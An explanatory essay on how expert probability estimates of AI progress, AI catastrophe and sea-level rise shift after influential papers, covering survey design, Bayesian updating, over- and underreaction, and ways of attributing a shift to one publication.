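# How expert probability estimates of AI progress change after influential papers

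## What does it mean for a paper to change an expert's probability estimate?

Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to ask specialists for probabilities or ranges for something nobody can yet measure. Climate scientists use it to estimate future sea-level rise, and survey teams use it to ask AI researchers when machines might outperform people. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked 13 ice-sheet experts the same questions in 2010 and again in 2012. The group's central estimate of how fast West Antarctica would be raising sea level by 2100 hardly changed, but its upper limit rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year.

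Bamber and Aspinall read the shift as a growing view that a marine ice-sheet instability, a self-reinforcing retreat of ice resting on bedrock below sea level, could begin in the coming century. This doesn't explain why the experts changed their minds. A particular study may have persuaded them, or two more years of satellite data, or conversations with colleagues. The cause is similarly uncertain when somebody claims that a new paper has shifted expert opinion on AI. Identifying it requires some knowledge of how surveyors obtain the estimates, because the procedure itself can cause a good deal of the change.

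### From a question to a number

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, calls elicited probabilities a potentially valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. In a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating them as a cheap alternative to doing the science. An elicited probability records an expert's belief, so it can change even if the ice sheet or AI system being assessed has not.

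Survey organisers first define the question, and small differences in the definition matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The later surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set a harder test, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both teams call their threshold high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but a later date under the harder definition would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

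Each expert then gives several numbers instead of one. Bamber and Aspinall asked for a median and a range that the expert thought 90% likely to contain the truth, which amounts to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who puts the 95th percentile at 10 millimetres a year thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is higher. An analyst can use these three points to approximate a probability distribution.

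The organisers now have a dozen distributions, or a thousand, and want one summary. They can line up the experts' answers and take the middle one, the median. Or they can average the distributions. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that expert *i* gives to the event happening by year *t*, the pooled distribution is

*F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)*,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights every expert counts for 1/*n*. In structured expert judgement, the organisers instead score the experts on test questions with known answers and give more weight to those who did well. Bamber and Aspinall used four such questions and multiplied two scores, one for how well the expert's ranges fitted the truth and one for how informative (roughly, how narrow) the ranges were. They say themselves that more test questions would have been better.

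AI surveys usually weight all respondents equally. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each researcher's three answers and averaged the curves. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve but took the median of each of its two parameters across respondents, partly because outliers affect a median less than a mean.

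For extreme outcomes, the choice between mean and median can determine whether there is any change to report. Suppose nine experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 41%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5%. If the tenth expert reads a reassuring paper and drops to 1%, the mean falls to 1% and the median doesn't change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports results from the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys that show a similar pattern. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median was 5% both times.

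### Why the tail gets its own figure

A tail estimate is either the probability that experts give to an extreme outcome or the value they give at an extreme percentile. It can't be inferred from the median alone, because distributions with the same median can have very different tails. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), 22 experts estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 in a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Their pooled median was 51 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres.

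Planners often care more about the larger figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fifth Assessment Report gave a likely range of 0.28 to 0.98 metres for sea-level rise by 2100. "Likely" meant a probability of at least 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside the range. The University of Southampton's *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* (2015) explains that this central range isn't enough for people in densely populated coastal zones, who generally want to avoid major damage under all circumstances. Stammer, Le Cozannet and Lowe (2019) make the same case for risk-averse users in general in *Framework for high-end estimates of sea level rise for stakeholder applications*. Horton and Grandey, who combine model projections with expert judgements, define their high-end projection as the 95th percentile under high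 emissions and consider it especially useful for long-lived infrastructure.

AI experts more often express extreme outcomes as a probability than as a quantity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Under such a framework, a paper that raised an estimate from 8% to 12% could change what an institution has to do, even though a catastrophe would still be unlikely.

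### Two ways of asking about a date

Surveys commonly ask when something will happen in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, the surveyor names a year and asks for the probability that the event will have happened by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, the surveyor names a probability, typically 10%, 50% or 90%, and asks by what year the event is that likely to have happened. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point out that the formats are logically equivalent, since the answers to both are points on the same curve of probability over time. But their respondents' answers differed between the formats, and the researchers found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

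In the 2023 survey, researchers who answered in the fixed-years format put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who answered in the fixed-probabilities format put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so its two surveys can be compared. But anyone who compares one team's fixed-years survey with another team's fixed-probabilities survey could mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of whatever was published in between.

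A tail estimate also looks different in each format:

| Tail | "What probability by year X?" | "In what year does the probability reach X?" |
|---|---|---|
| Very early arrival | The probability given for a near year | The year given for 10% |
| No arrival by a late date | 100% minus the probability given for a distant year | The year given for 90%, or the answer "never" |
| Catastrophe | A probability, with or without a deadline | Not usually asked this way |

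The early tail is perhaps the most overlooked part of a forecast. The researchers who in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 also, as a group, gave it a 10% chance by 2027, only four years ahead. If a paper made an early date more plausible, the same change could be described as a higher probability for a near year or as an earlier year for the 10% chance.

The late tail depends heavily on which answers a survey allows. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 16.5% did so when asked for the year at which HLMI would be 90% likely. The published medians and means exclude those answers. Respondents could also enter any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean year for a 50% chance out to 2081, compared with a median of 2040. The gamma curve rules out "never" because it always rises to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise caution about the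 far end of their forecasts.

A newer design avoids the problem by splitting the question in two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened at all. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. The 2050 figure is therefore a conditional forecast, which assumes that the event occurs. A person with both these views would give the event a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach even odds some years later. This 2050 figure and the 2047 figure from the AI Impacts survey are different quantities, and the two surveys also use different definitions.

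Questions about AI catastrophe usually don't specify a date, but their wording can still affect the estimates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked different respondents several versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

### The same people, or new ones

A survey wave is one round of a repeated survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves of its survey: 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For each wave, the team invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues and used the answers of those who responded. This design, called a repeated cross-section, can show that opinion in a field has changed, but not that any particular researcher has changed their mind.

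A matched panel consists of people who answered the same question in two or more waves. The 13 ice-sheet experts are one example. Zhang and colleagues created another in 2019 by resurveying respondents to the 2016 AI survey, and they also surveyed a fresh sample. Between the 2016 and 2019 cross-sections, the year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people they could match, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the second shift was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that individual researchers had grown more sceptical while the field's overall forecast barely changed.

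The main problem with panels is that people drop out. Of the 352 researchers from the 2016 survey, 84 replied to Zhang and colleagues, and 49 gave usable answers. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI much sooner. The panel can still show how its own members' estimates changed, but we can only guess whether the estimates of the other 300 or so researchers changed in the same way.

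Estimates are also noisy, since people rarely give exactly the same number when asked the same question twice. Bamber and Aspinall sensibly asked their experts not to look up their old answers, and then asked whether their views had changed significantly since 2010. For those who reported no change, the differences between old and new answers show how much an estimate varies without a significant change of view.

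### What "the paper changed the estimate" can mean

Taken literally, a paper changes an expert's probability estimate when the expert reads it and gives a different number because of it. Checking this requires that expert's estimates from before and after reading the paper. Individual estimates can change much more than the average does. Between the first and eighth waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 15% of participants raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by more than one level on a ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The experts' average rose by only 0.2.

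More often, people have only a change in a group summary, which is weaker evidence about whether individual experts changed their minds. A median can stay the same while a minority revise their estimates sharply, and a mean can jump because of a few people at the extremes, as in the example of the ten experts.

A group's probability estimate can also change because its membership changed. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those educated in North America gave the same chance within 74 years, so a new mix of respondents could shift the combined estimate even if nobody changed their mind. AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, and found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. A gradual change in who publishes at the venues is harder to check. According to Portfolio's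 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 wave, the survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its invitations.

Finally, something else that happened around the same time as the paper may have changed the experts' estimates. The 2023 wave followed the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and a burst of government activity. Any of these could have contributed to the 13-year shift, as could any paper from those months. The procedure can also change estimates. In the MIT study, experts saw their peers' reasoning between rounds before revising their answers, so their estimates could change without new evidence from outside. Attributing a change to a paper requires some idea of what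 the same experts would have said without it, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't provide.

Much of the influential evidence in AI never appears in a journal, so it makes sense to count technical reports and benchmark results, which also report specific findings, as papers. On 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel closed, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its time-horizon benchmark. This benchmark measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The panel had questions about the benchmark, so an expert who answered on 9 May may have known the new score, which those who answered in April could not have seen.

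A product release differs from a paper because people who try a new system form their own impression of it, with no single claim to accept or dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the release of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as an example of an event whose effect repeated questions can detect. But laboratories often publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, and then nobody can tell from two survey waves whether respondents were reacting to the model or to the scores.

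## How far should one paper move the tail of a forecast?

To judge whether experts overreact to a paper, we need some idea of how strongly they ought to react. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

*odds after the paper = odds before the paper × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 2% probability means odds of 2 to 98. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the paper's finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the finding is equally likely either way, so forecasters should not change their estimates because of it.

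An extreme outcome is often far more likely if a particular mechanism exists. In climate science, one proposed mechanism is marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs left by collapsed ice shelves would fail one after another. A paper about such a mechanism can affect the middle of a forecast and its tail quite differently.

### A still median and a moving tail

In an invented example, an expert is forecasting sea-level rise in centimetres. If a certain mechanism doesn't exist, she thinks the rise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. If it does exist, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 30. She gives the mechanism a 2% chance of existing, so her overall forecast is a mixture, with 98% of the weight on the first curve and 2% on the second.

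She then reads a paper that supports the mechanism. She thinks a study like this had a 49% chance of producing its finding if the mechanism exists and a 9% chance if it doesn't, which makes the likelihood ratio 49/9, or about 5.4. Her odds go from 2:98 to 10:90, or a 10% chance that the mechanism exists. The table gives her forecast before and after she read the paper, along with two other cases.

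| Probability of the mechanism | Likelihood ratio needed to get there from 2% | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 30 | 58 | 1% |
| 5% | 2.6 | 31 | 67 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 32 | 100 | 5% |
| 20% | 12 | 35 | 120 | 10% |

Her median rises by about 2 centimetres and her 95th percentile by about 42. The median hardly changes because 90% of the weight is still on the first curve. When the mechanism has a 2% chance, the second curve has too little weight to fill the top 5% of the distribution, so the 95th percentile stays in the upper part of the first curve. At 10%, the upper half of the second curve fills the top 5%, so the 95th percentile is that curve's mean, 100 centimetres.

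It can therefore be rational for an expert to shift the tail of her forecast a lot even if the median doesn't move. An expert who nearly doubles her upper estimate after one paper may have changed her belief in the underlying mechanism by only eight percentage points. The shift also depends on her initial belief, so two experts who agree completely about the paper can report very different shifts. A colleague who began at 0.1% and accepted the same likelihood ratio would end up at about 0.5%, and his 95th percentile would stay at about 55.

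### Reasons to discount a finding

For a real paper, the expert has to guess both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and for several reasons the ratio should often be closer to 1 than the finding suggests.

The finding may depend on a single model. If that model contains a wrong assumption, it may show the mechanism in every run, and a hundred runs would then be little more evidence than one. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, point out that adding new structural mechanisms to ice-sheet models can radically change the results. So an expert needs to ask how likely the finding would be in another reasonable model, and often can't answer that from a single paper.

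Replication by a team with different data or methods would help rule out such errors. Without it, our expert might think the finding had a 20% chance of appearing by mistake, instead of 9%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 5.4 to about 2.5, and she gives the mechanism a probability of just under 5%. Her 95th percentile rises to about 66 instead of 100.

Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose five teams looked for the mechanism independently and only teams with a positive result publish. The chance of at least one positive paper is 97% if the mechanism exists and 38% if it doesn't. Someone who knows only that a positive paper has appeared should use a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, even if the team that wrote it did everything right.

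Finally, the expert may already know the finding from a preprint or a colleague. If she heard about it last year and moved from 2% to 10% then, formal publication should move her only slightly now, because peer review makes an error less likely. If she forgets this and counts the finding twice, she will end up at 38%, with a 95th percentile of about 133. Earlier exposure also complicates comparisons between two survey waves, because if a result circulated informally before the first wave, a rational panel may not react to its publication.

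### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Before our expert reads the paper, she sees a 9.8% chance that it supports the mechanism, which would raise her estimate to 10%, and a 90.2% chance that it doesn't, which would lower her estimate to about 1.1%. Weighted by their chances, these two possible estimates average 2%, her starting estimate. The same is true for any Bayesian about to receive evidence. If she expected the paper to raise her estimate on average, she would have a reason to raise it before reading.

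Most papers on an unlikely mechanism should therefore lower its probability a little, while a rare one should raise it a lot. Papers reporting that a search for a catastrophe found nothing seldom become famous, so an analyst who studies only famous papers may well find that tail estimates usually rose afterwards, even if every expert updated correctly. Revisions should average to zero across all the findings that could have appeared, and the famous ones are a biased sample of those.

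Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed that if a forecast of an event contains all the information available at the time, later revisions to it should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. He tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive, so a revision in one direction tended to be followed by more in the same direction.

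One explanation is that forecasters react too slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters took time to process new information. The pattern also fitted forecasters who avoided large, rapid changes because they disliked appearing inconsistent. Such an expert might respond to our paper by raising her estimate from 2% to 4%, then 7%, then 10% over three surveys. Her final estimate is right, but anyone who knew her habits could have predicted the last two steps after seeing the first.

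The test needs forecasts with a fixed target. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England working paper on UK inflation, notes that some checks of whether forecasters use all available information work only with such forecasts. If researchers ask each year about "20 years from now", the target date becomes a year later each time, and some of the change in the answers comes from that shift.

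The test is even harder to apply to a group. Suppose a different fifth of a panel reads a paper each year, and each reader immediately revises their forecast correctly. The panel's average will drift predictably in one direction for five years, even though no one was slow to respond to what they read. A gradual change in a group's forecast may therefore result from a paper spreading slowly, so it is weak evidence of how well people reason once they have read it.

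### Changing your mind too much

The opposite fault is to keep making large revisions without learning much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, the average movement over any period must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

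The proof is short. If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A Bayesian's next probability *q* equals, on average, her current probability *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when someone above 50% lowers their estimate or someone below 50% raises it. Persistent excess movement therefore means a person keeps moving back towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty.

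Suppose an expert gives a hypothesis a 20% probability, raises it to 50% after a striking paper, and returns to 20% when another team fails to reproduce the result. Forecasts about LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, rose and fell in broadly this way in 2023. The expert's movement is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Her uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and falls back to 0.16, so the overall reduction is zero.

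One path like that looks bad but proves nothing, because evidence sometimes conflicts. Augenblick and Rabin give an example of a Bayesian who starts at 50% and receives two signals, each of which is right three times out of four. The signals disagree three times in eight. She then goes to 75% and back to 50%, or to 25% and back, so her movement is 0.125 and her uncertainty hasn't fallen. The other five times, the signals agree and she ends at 90% or 10%, with her uncertainty falling by more than her movement. Across all eight cases, her movement and the fall in her uncertainty both average 0.1.

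A single series of estimates can still be suspicious if it moves enough. For an event whose outcome eventually becomes known, one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a Bayesian who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. An expert would have to change her estimate by 30 points about 25 times before we could reject the hypothesis that she is Bayesian on that basis.

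In practice, the test pools forecasts from many people on many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests that how much someone moves is a fairly stable trait.

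The test is less helpful for tail estimates. Going from 2% to 10% adds only 0.0064 to movement, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on datasets with a total movement below 3. About 470 experts would have to make this revision to reach that minimum. Noise in people's answers also adds to measured movement, even when nobody is reacting to anything.

Many surveys also ask for a quantity or a date rather than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of best guesses can't be tested in this way without the uncertainty around each one. A ten-year jump in an expected date might be enormous for someone who was sure of the decade and trivial for someone who thought the event could happen any time in the next two centuries.

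### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the likelihood ratio and measure exactly how far people depart from Bayes' rule. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

In their main experiment, 500 participants saw the composition of a green and a purple deck of cards. In the simplest version, the share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. A computer picked a deck at random and drew a card from it. Participants saw the card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios ranging from about 1.02 for very similar decks to about 20 for very different ones.

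Almost all participants updated in the right direction, but with the weakest cards they behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that people switched from overreacting to underreacting when a card had a 64% chance of coming from the deck it favoured, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Most earlier experiments had used stronger evidence, which helps explain why they mainly found underreaction.

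Augenblick and colleagues suggest that this happens because people know which way to update but are unsure how far, so they shift their guess towards a moderate update, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. If our invented expert followed the curve fitted to the card experiment, she would treat a likelihood ratio of 5.4 as about 3.7. She would then give the mechanism a probability of 7% instead of 10%, and her 95th percentile would be about 84 instead of 100.

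We shouldn't take those figures as a prediction about real experts, but the pattern also appears outside decks of cards. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game progressed. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted late, when it is much stronger evidence. Betting data from about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for stock-index options also showed excess movement long before the outcome, when news tends to be weak, and less or none close to it.

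An expert reading a paper differs from these people in ways that could matter. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people pay attention to the evidence, can easily see which way it points, and can estimate its strength reasonably well while knowing that the estimate is imperfect. A busy researcher may never open a minor paper, and so underreact to weak evidence. She may also have a stake in the question, perhaps because the paper supports or contradicts her own model, and this may lead her to misjudge its strength in a consistent direction. But participants with more practice at the card task made smaller errors, so experience with a certain kind of study might help.

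The starting probabilities also differ. A follow-up experiment varied the prior only between 25% and 50%, whereas an expert might give an extreme mechanism 2%. At such low values, base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior beliefs, could cause much larger errors. An expert who ignored her prior and started from 50% would put the mechanism at 84% after reading our paper. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that in a model of this bias, a person's beliefs end up reflecting the most recent evidence.

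The wording of the question may even determine whether people underreact or overreact. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same signals and asked either about the underlying state of the world or about a future outcome. People underreacted when inferring the state and overreacted when revising the forecast. If the same holds for experts reading a new paper on ice sheets, they might revise their estimates too little when asked whether a mechanism is real and too much when asked how far the sea will rise. Most surveys of the kind described so far use the second sort of question.

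*Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty* (Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, 2026) reports an experiment closer to reading research. The researchers asked 1,036 US residents for their inflation expectations, showed them a professional forecast and the forecaster's accuracy record, and asked again. People moved towards the forecast, but less so if the forecaster had a worse record, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. They also moved less when the researchers presented the same information in a more complicated way, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. If specialists are similar, a paper with a simple headline number will shift their estimates more than an equally strong paper that takes effort to understand. However, complexity may hinder specialists less than it hinders the public, and the experiment doesn't test that.

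I know of no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out, but the experiments make it unsafe to assume that experts generally overreact.

### Negative learning

Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a surprising finding in a good paper can easily increase it, even for an expert who applies Bayes' rule correctly. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the expert's forecast rises from about 18 to 27 when her probability for the mechanism rises from 2% to 10%, because she is no longer fairly sure that she can ignore it.

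Research can also lead opinion away from the truth, sometimes for years, which climate researchers call negative learning. Suppose our mechanism exists, but every model in use leaves out the physics behind it. The expert thinks each study has a 49% chance of detecting the mechanism, when the studies are actually no more likely to report it than if it didn't exist. Five papers in a row find nothing. She applies Bayes' rule correctly each time, and her probability that the mechanism exists falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Her 95th percentile settles at 55, and her forecast is now narrower but further from the truth than when she began.

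She got the likelihood ratio wrong, and more papers of the same kind would only increase her error. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a review of the chemistry of the ozone layer, warns that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. This is called negative learning, and it is also suspected in research on the dynamics of the West Antarctic ice sheet and in some projections of population and energy use. It isn't the norm everywhere. For instance, demographers' projections of the world's population in 2000 were reasonably accurate from the late 1950s onwards.

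Sriver and colleagues use the term more loosely, to describe how assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged as models and physical understanding advanced. Divergence alone doesn't show that anyone has moved away from the right answer, which nobody will know for decades. The experts may have discovered that their earlier ranges were too narrow. Sriver and colleagues note that experts tend to be overconfident, and that this was true even of historical estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron. If a group starts out overconfident, a paper that widens the tail could improve its forecast, whether or not the mechanism the paper proposes turns out to be real.

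## How can a shift in estimates be traced to one publication?

Before asking whether experts overreacted to a paper, we need to know that they reacted to it. We can't observe what an expert would have estimated on the same day without the paper, so every method uses a substitute, and some substitutes are much better than others. The substitute might be the estimates of last year's respondents, the expert's own earlier answer, the forecast from the day before publication, or the estimate of a colleague who never saw the paper.

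### Comparing two survey waves

The cheapest method compares two repeated cross-sections, from before and after publication. If the sampling and wording stayed the same, a difference larger than sampling error shows that opinion among respondents has shifted, but a change in the mix of respondents can cause that shift by itself. Suppose theorists give a catastrophe a 20% chance on average, and experimentalists give it 5%. A survey with 30% theorists will produce a mean of 9.5%, and one with 60% theorists will produce 14%, even if nobody's views have changed. The analyst can reweight the second sample to match the first, but only on characteristics that the survey recorded, which probably don't include whether people opened the invitation because they were worried.

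Researchers can check whether a paper caused a shift by asking the same respondents a question on which the paper has no bearing. For example, a paper about ice cliffs might raise estimates of sea-level rise, but it gives respondents no reason to raise their estimates of methane from thawing permafrost. If both estimates went up, a more pessimistic sample is a likelier explanation than the paper. Even if only the sea-level estimates went up, the shift has many possible causes, because a field publishes a lot in the year or more between survey waves.

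In a matched panel, the same experts answer before and after publication, so new respondents can't shift the average. The analyst subtracts each expert's first answer from their second and averages the differences, which cancels out long-standing disagreements between experts. But panels are usually small, which makes real changes easy to miss.

Take a panel of 49, the number of AI researchers whom Zhang and colleagues could match, and suppose that individual changes in a probability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the mean change is then

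20 / √49 ≈ 2.9 points.

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed mean change in a panel of 49 has to be about twice the standard error, or just under 6 points. The panel would miss a true change of that size about half the time. For the conventional 80% chance of detection, the true change must be about 8 points. The panel would miss a true change of 3 points more than 80% of the time, and reliably detecting it would take about 350 people. If a panel of 49 did detect it, the reported change would be at least 1.9 times the true one, since nothing smaller would have been significant.

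Two separate samples would be less sensitive. If experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, comparing two samples of 49 people each could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more.

These figures are based on the assumption that most of the panel moves a little. A tail estimate may well move because a few people change their minds a lot, and the usual test is particularly bad at detecting that. If one panelist goes from 0% to 60% and the other 48 don't move, the mean rises by 1.2 points, which is one standard error. The result would be the same if she had gone to 5% or 100%, because a bigger jump increases the mean change and its standard error in the same proportion. However far they moved, at least four of the 49 panelists would have to change their estimates for the test to detect a shift.

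Panel data can also mislead an analyst who selects a subgroup by its first-wave estimates. Some experts who gave very high estimates did so partly by chance, and they will tend to give lower ones next time even if nothing has changed their views. Before concluding that a reassuring paper calmed the most worried experts, an analyst should check whether the least worried became more worried over the same period.

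One improvement is to ask respondents whether they have read the paper. If readers raised their estimates by 7 points and non-readers by 5, at most about 2 points can be attributed to the paper, unless non-readers had picked up its message second-hand. But someone who is already growing more concerned about ice cliffs is more likely to read a paper about them, so even those 2 points could have come without it.

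### Asking experts why they changed

Experts may know why their estimates changed. Bamber and Aspinall asked the experts on their ice-sheet panel whether their views had changed significantly, and a survey can also ask why. The answers are most useful for ruling a paper out. If hardly anyone who revised their estimate has heard of the paper, it probably wasn't the main cause.

When a survey asks experts whether a paper changed their estimates, a yes is harder to interpret than a no. An expert who says yes has to guess what she would have estimated without the paper, and she may credit a famous paper because it comes easily to mind. Naming the paper in the question makes this more likely. A careful survey would first ask an open question about reasons, then show a list of papers that includes an invented one. If 15% of respondents say the invented paper influenced them, the figures for the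 real papers should be reduced by a similar amount.

The reasons people give can be honest and still be a poor guide to the size of an effect. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) showed Brazilian municipal officials the results of trials of different sizes. In a follow-up survey, 59% of those who preferred the larger trials gave statistical precision as a reason. Consistent with this, the officials did give larger trials more weight. But a trial in Colombia had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, and although the researchers roughly calculated that it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's earlier estimate, it got 1.8 times as much.

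Reasons that forecasters write down at the time are better evidence than reasons they recall a year later. Some forecasting platforms and expert panels ask for a short rationale with each estimate. An analyst can count how often these rationales mention a paper before and after its publication, and compare the revisions of forecasters who mention it with those of forecasters who don't. Whoever codes the rationales shouldn't see the estimates, or they may find influence wherever an estimate went up.

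Forecasters sometimes cite a paper to dismiss it, or to justify a change they made for other reasons, so a mention doesn't prove that the paper influenced them. A paper may also have influenced forecasters who don't mention it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked participants to explain their estimates of what certain aid programmes achieve. Extremely few explanations referred to differences between the places where programmes run, which could have been a good reason to discount a result, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some participants had considered these differences without saying so.

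### Daily forecasts around a publication date

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms record estimates every day, so an analyst can run an event study, which compares the forecast just before publication with the forecast just after. Other events are much less likely to explain a shift over a few days than a shift between two annual surveys.

Forecasts also move when nothing much has happened, so the analyst needs to measure ordinary movements using placebo dates, when no comparable paper appeared. Suppose a forecast rises from 12% to 15% in the two days after a paper comes out. The analyst applies the same calculation to 200 two-day placebo periods. If the forecast moved by at least 3 percentage points in 30 of them, movements this large occur 15% of the time anyway, and the rise is weak evidence that the paper had an effect. If it did so in only two, something unusual probably happened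 around the publication date. The analyst should choose the placebo dates by a rule set in advance, because picking quiet periods would make the paper look important.

Even an event study can't separate the effect of a paper from that of a product launched on the same day. Measuring forecasts over a short window misses people who take a month to read the paper, but a longer window also captures reactions to other news. If a forecast was already rising the week before publication, the cause may be a leaked draft or a trend unrelated to the paper.

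In markets, the price of an unlikely event can stay the same even after a paper changes many traders' minds. A trader who thinks a price of 3% should be 1% can make only a small profit by correcting it, and may have to tie up money for years to do so. On platforms that average people's forecasts, the average can move when most forecasters haven't changed their minds, because a few active users may account for most of the movement on a given day.

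If a paper comes out while a survey is open, the analyst can make a similar comparison between people who answered before publication and people who answered after. This was possible when METR published its score for the Mythos model three days before a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel closed. But people who answer in the last three days may be busier or less interested than those who answer right away, so the analyst should check how late respondents differed from early ones in previous waves, when no such result came out.

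### Asking before anyone knows the result

Researchers can also ask experts for conditional forecasts before a paper appears. Suppose an expert gives a hypothesis a 10% chance, and a team is about to publish a test of it. She thinks a positive result has a 20% chance and would raise her estimate to 30%, while a negative result would lower it to 5%. The gap between 5% and 30% can't be explained by new respondents, other news or the passing of time, because one person gave all the answers on one day. The answers can also be used to calculate how strong she thinks the evidence would be. A positive result would move her odds from 10:90 to 30:70, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

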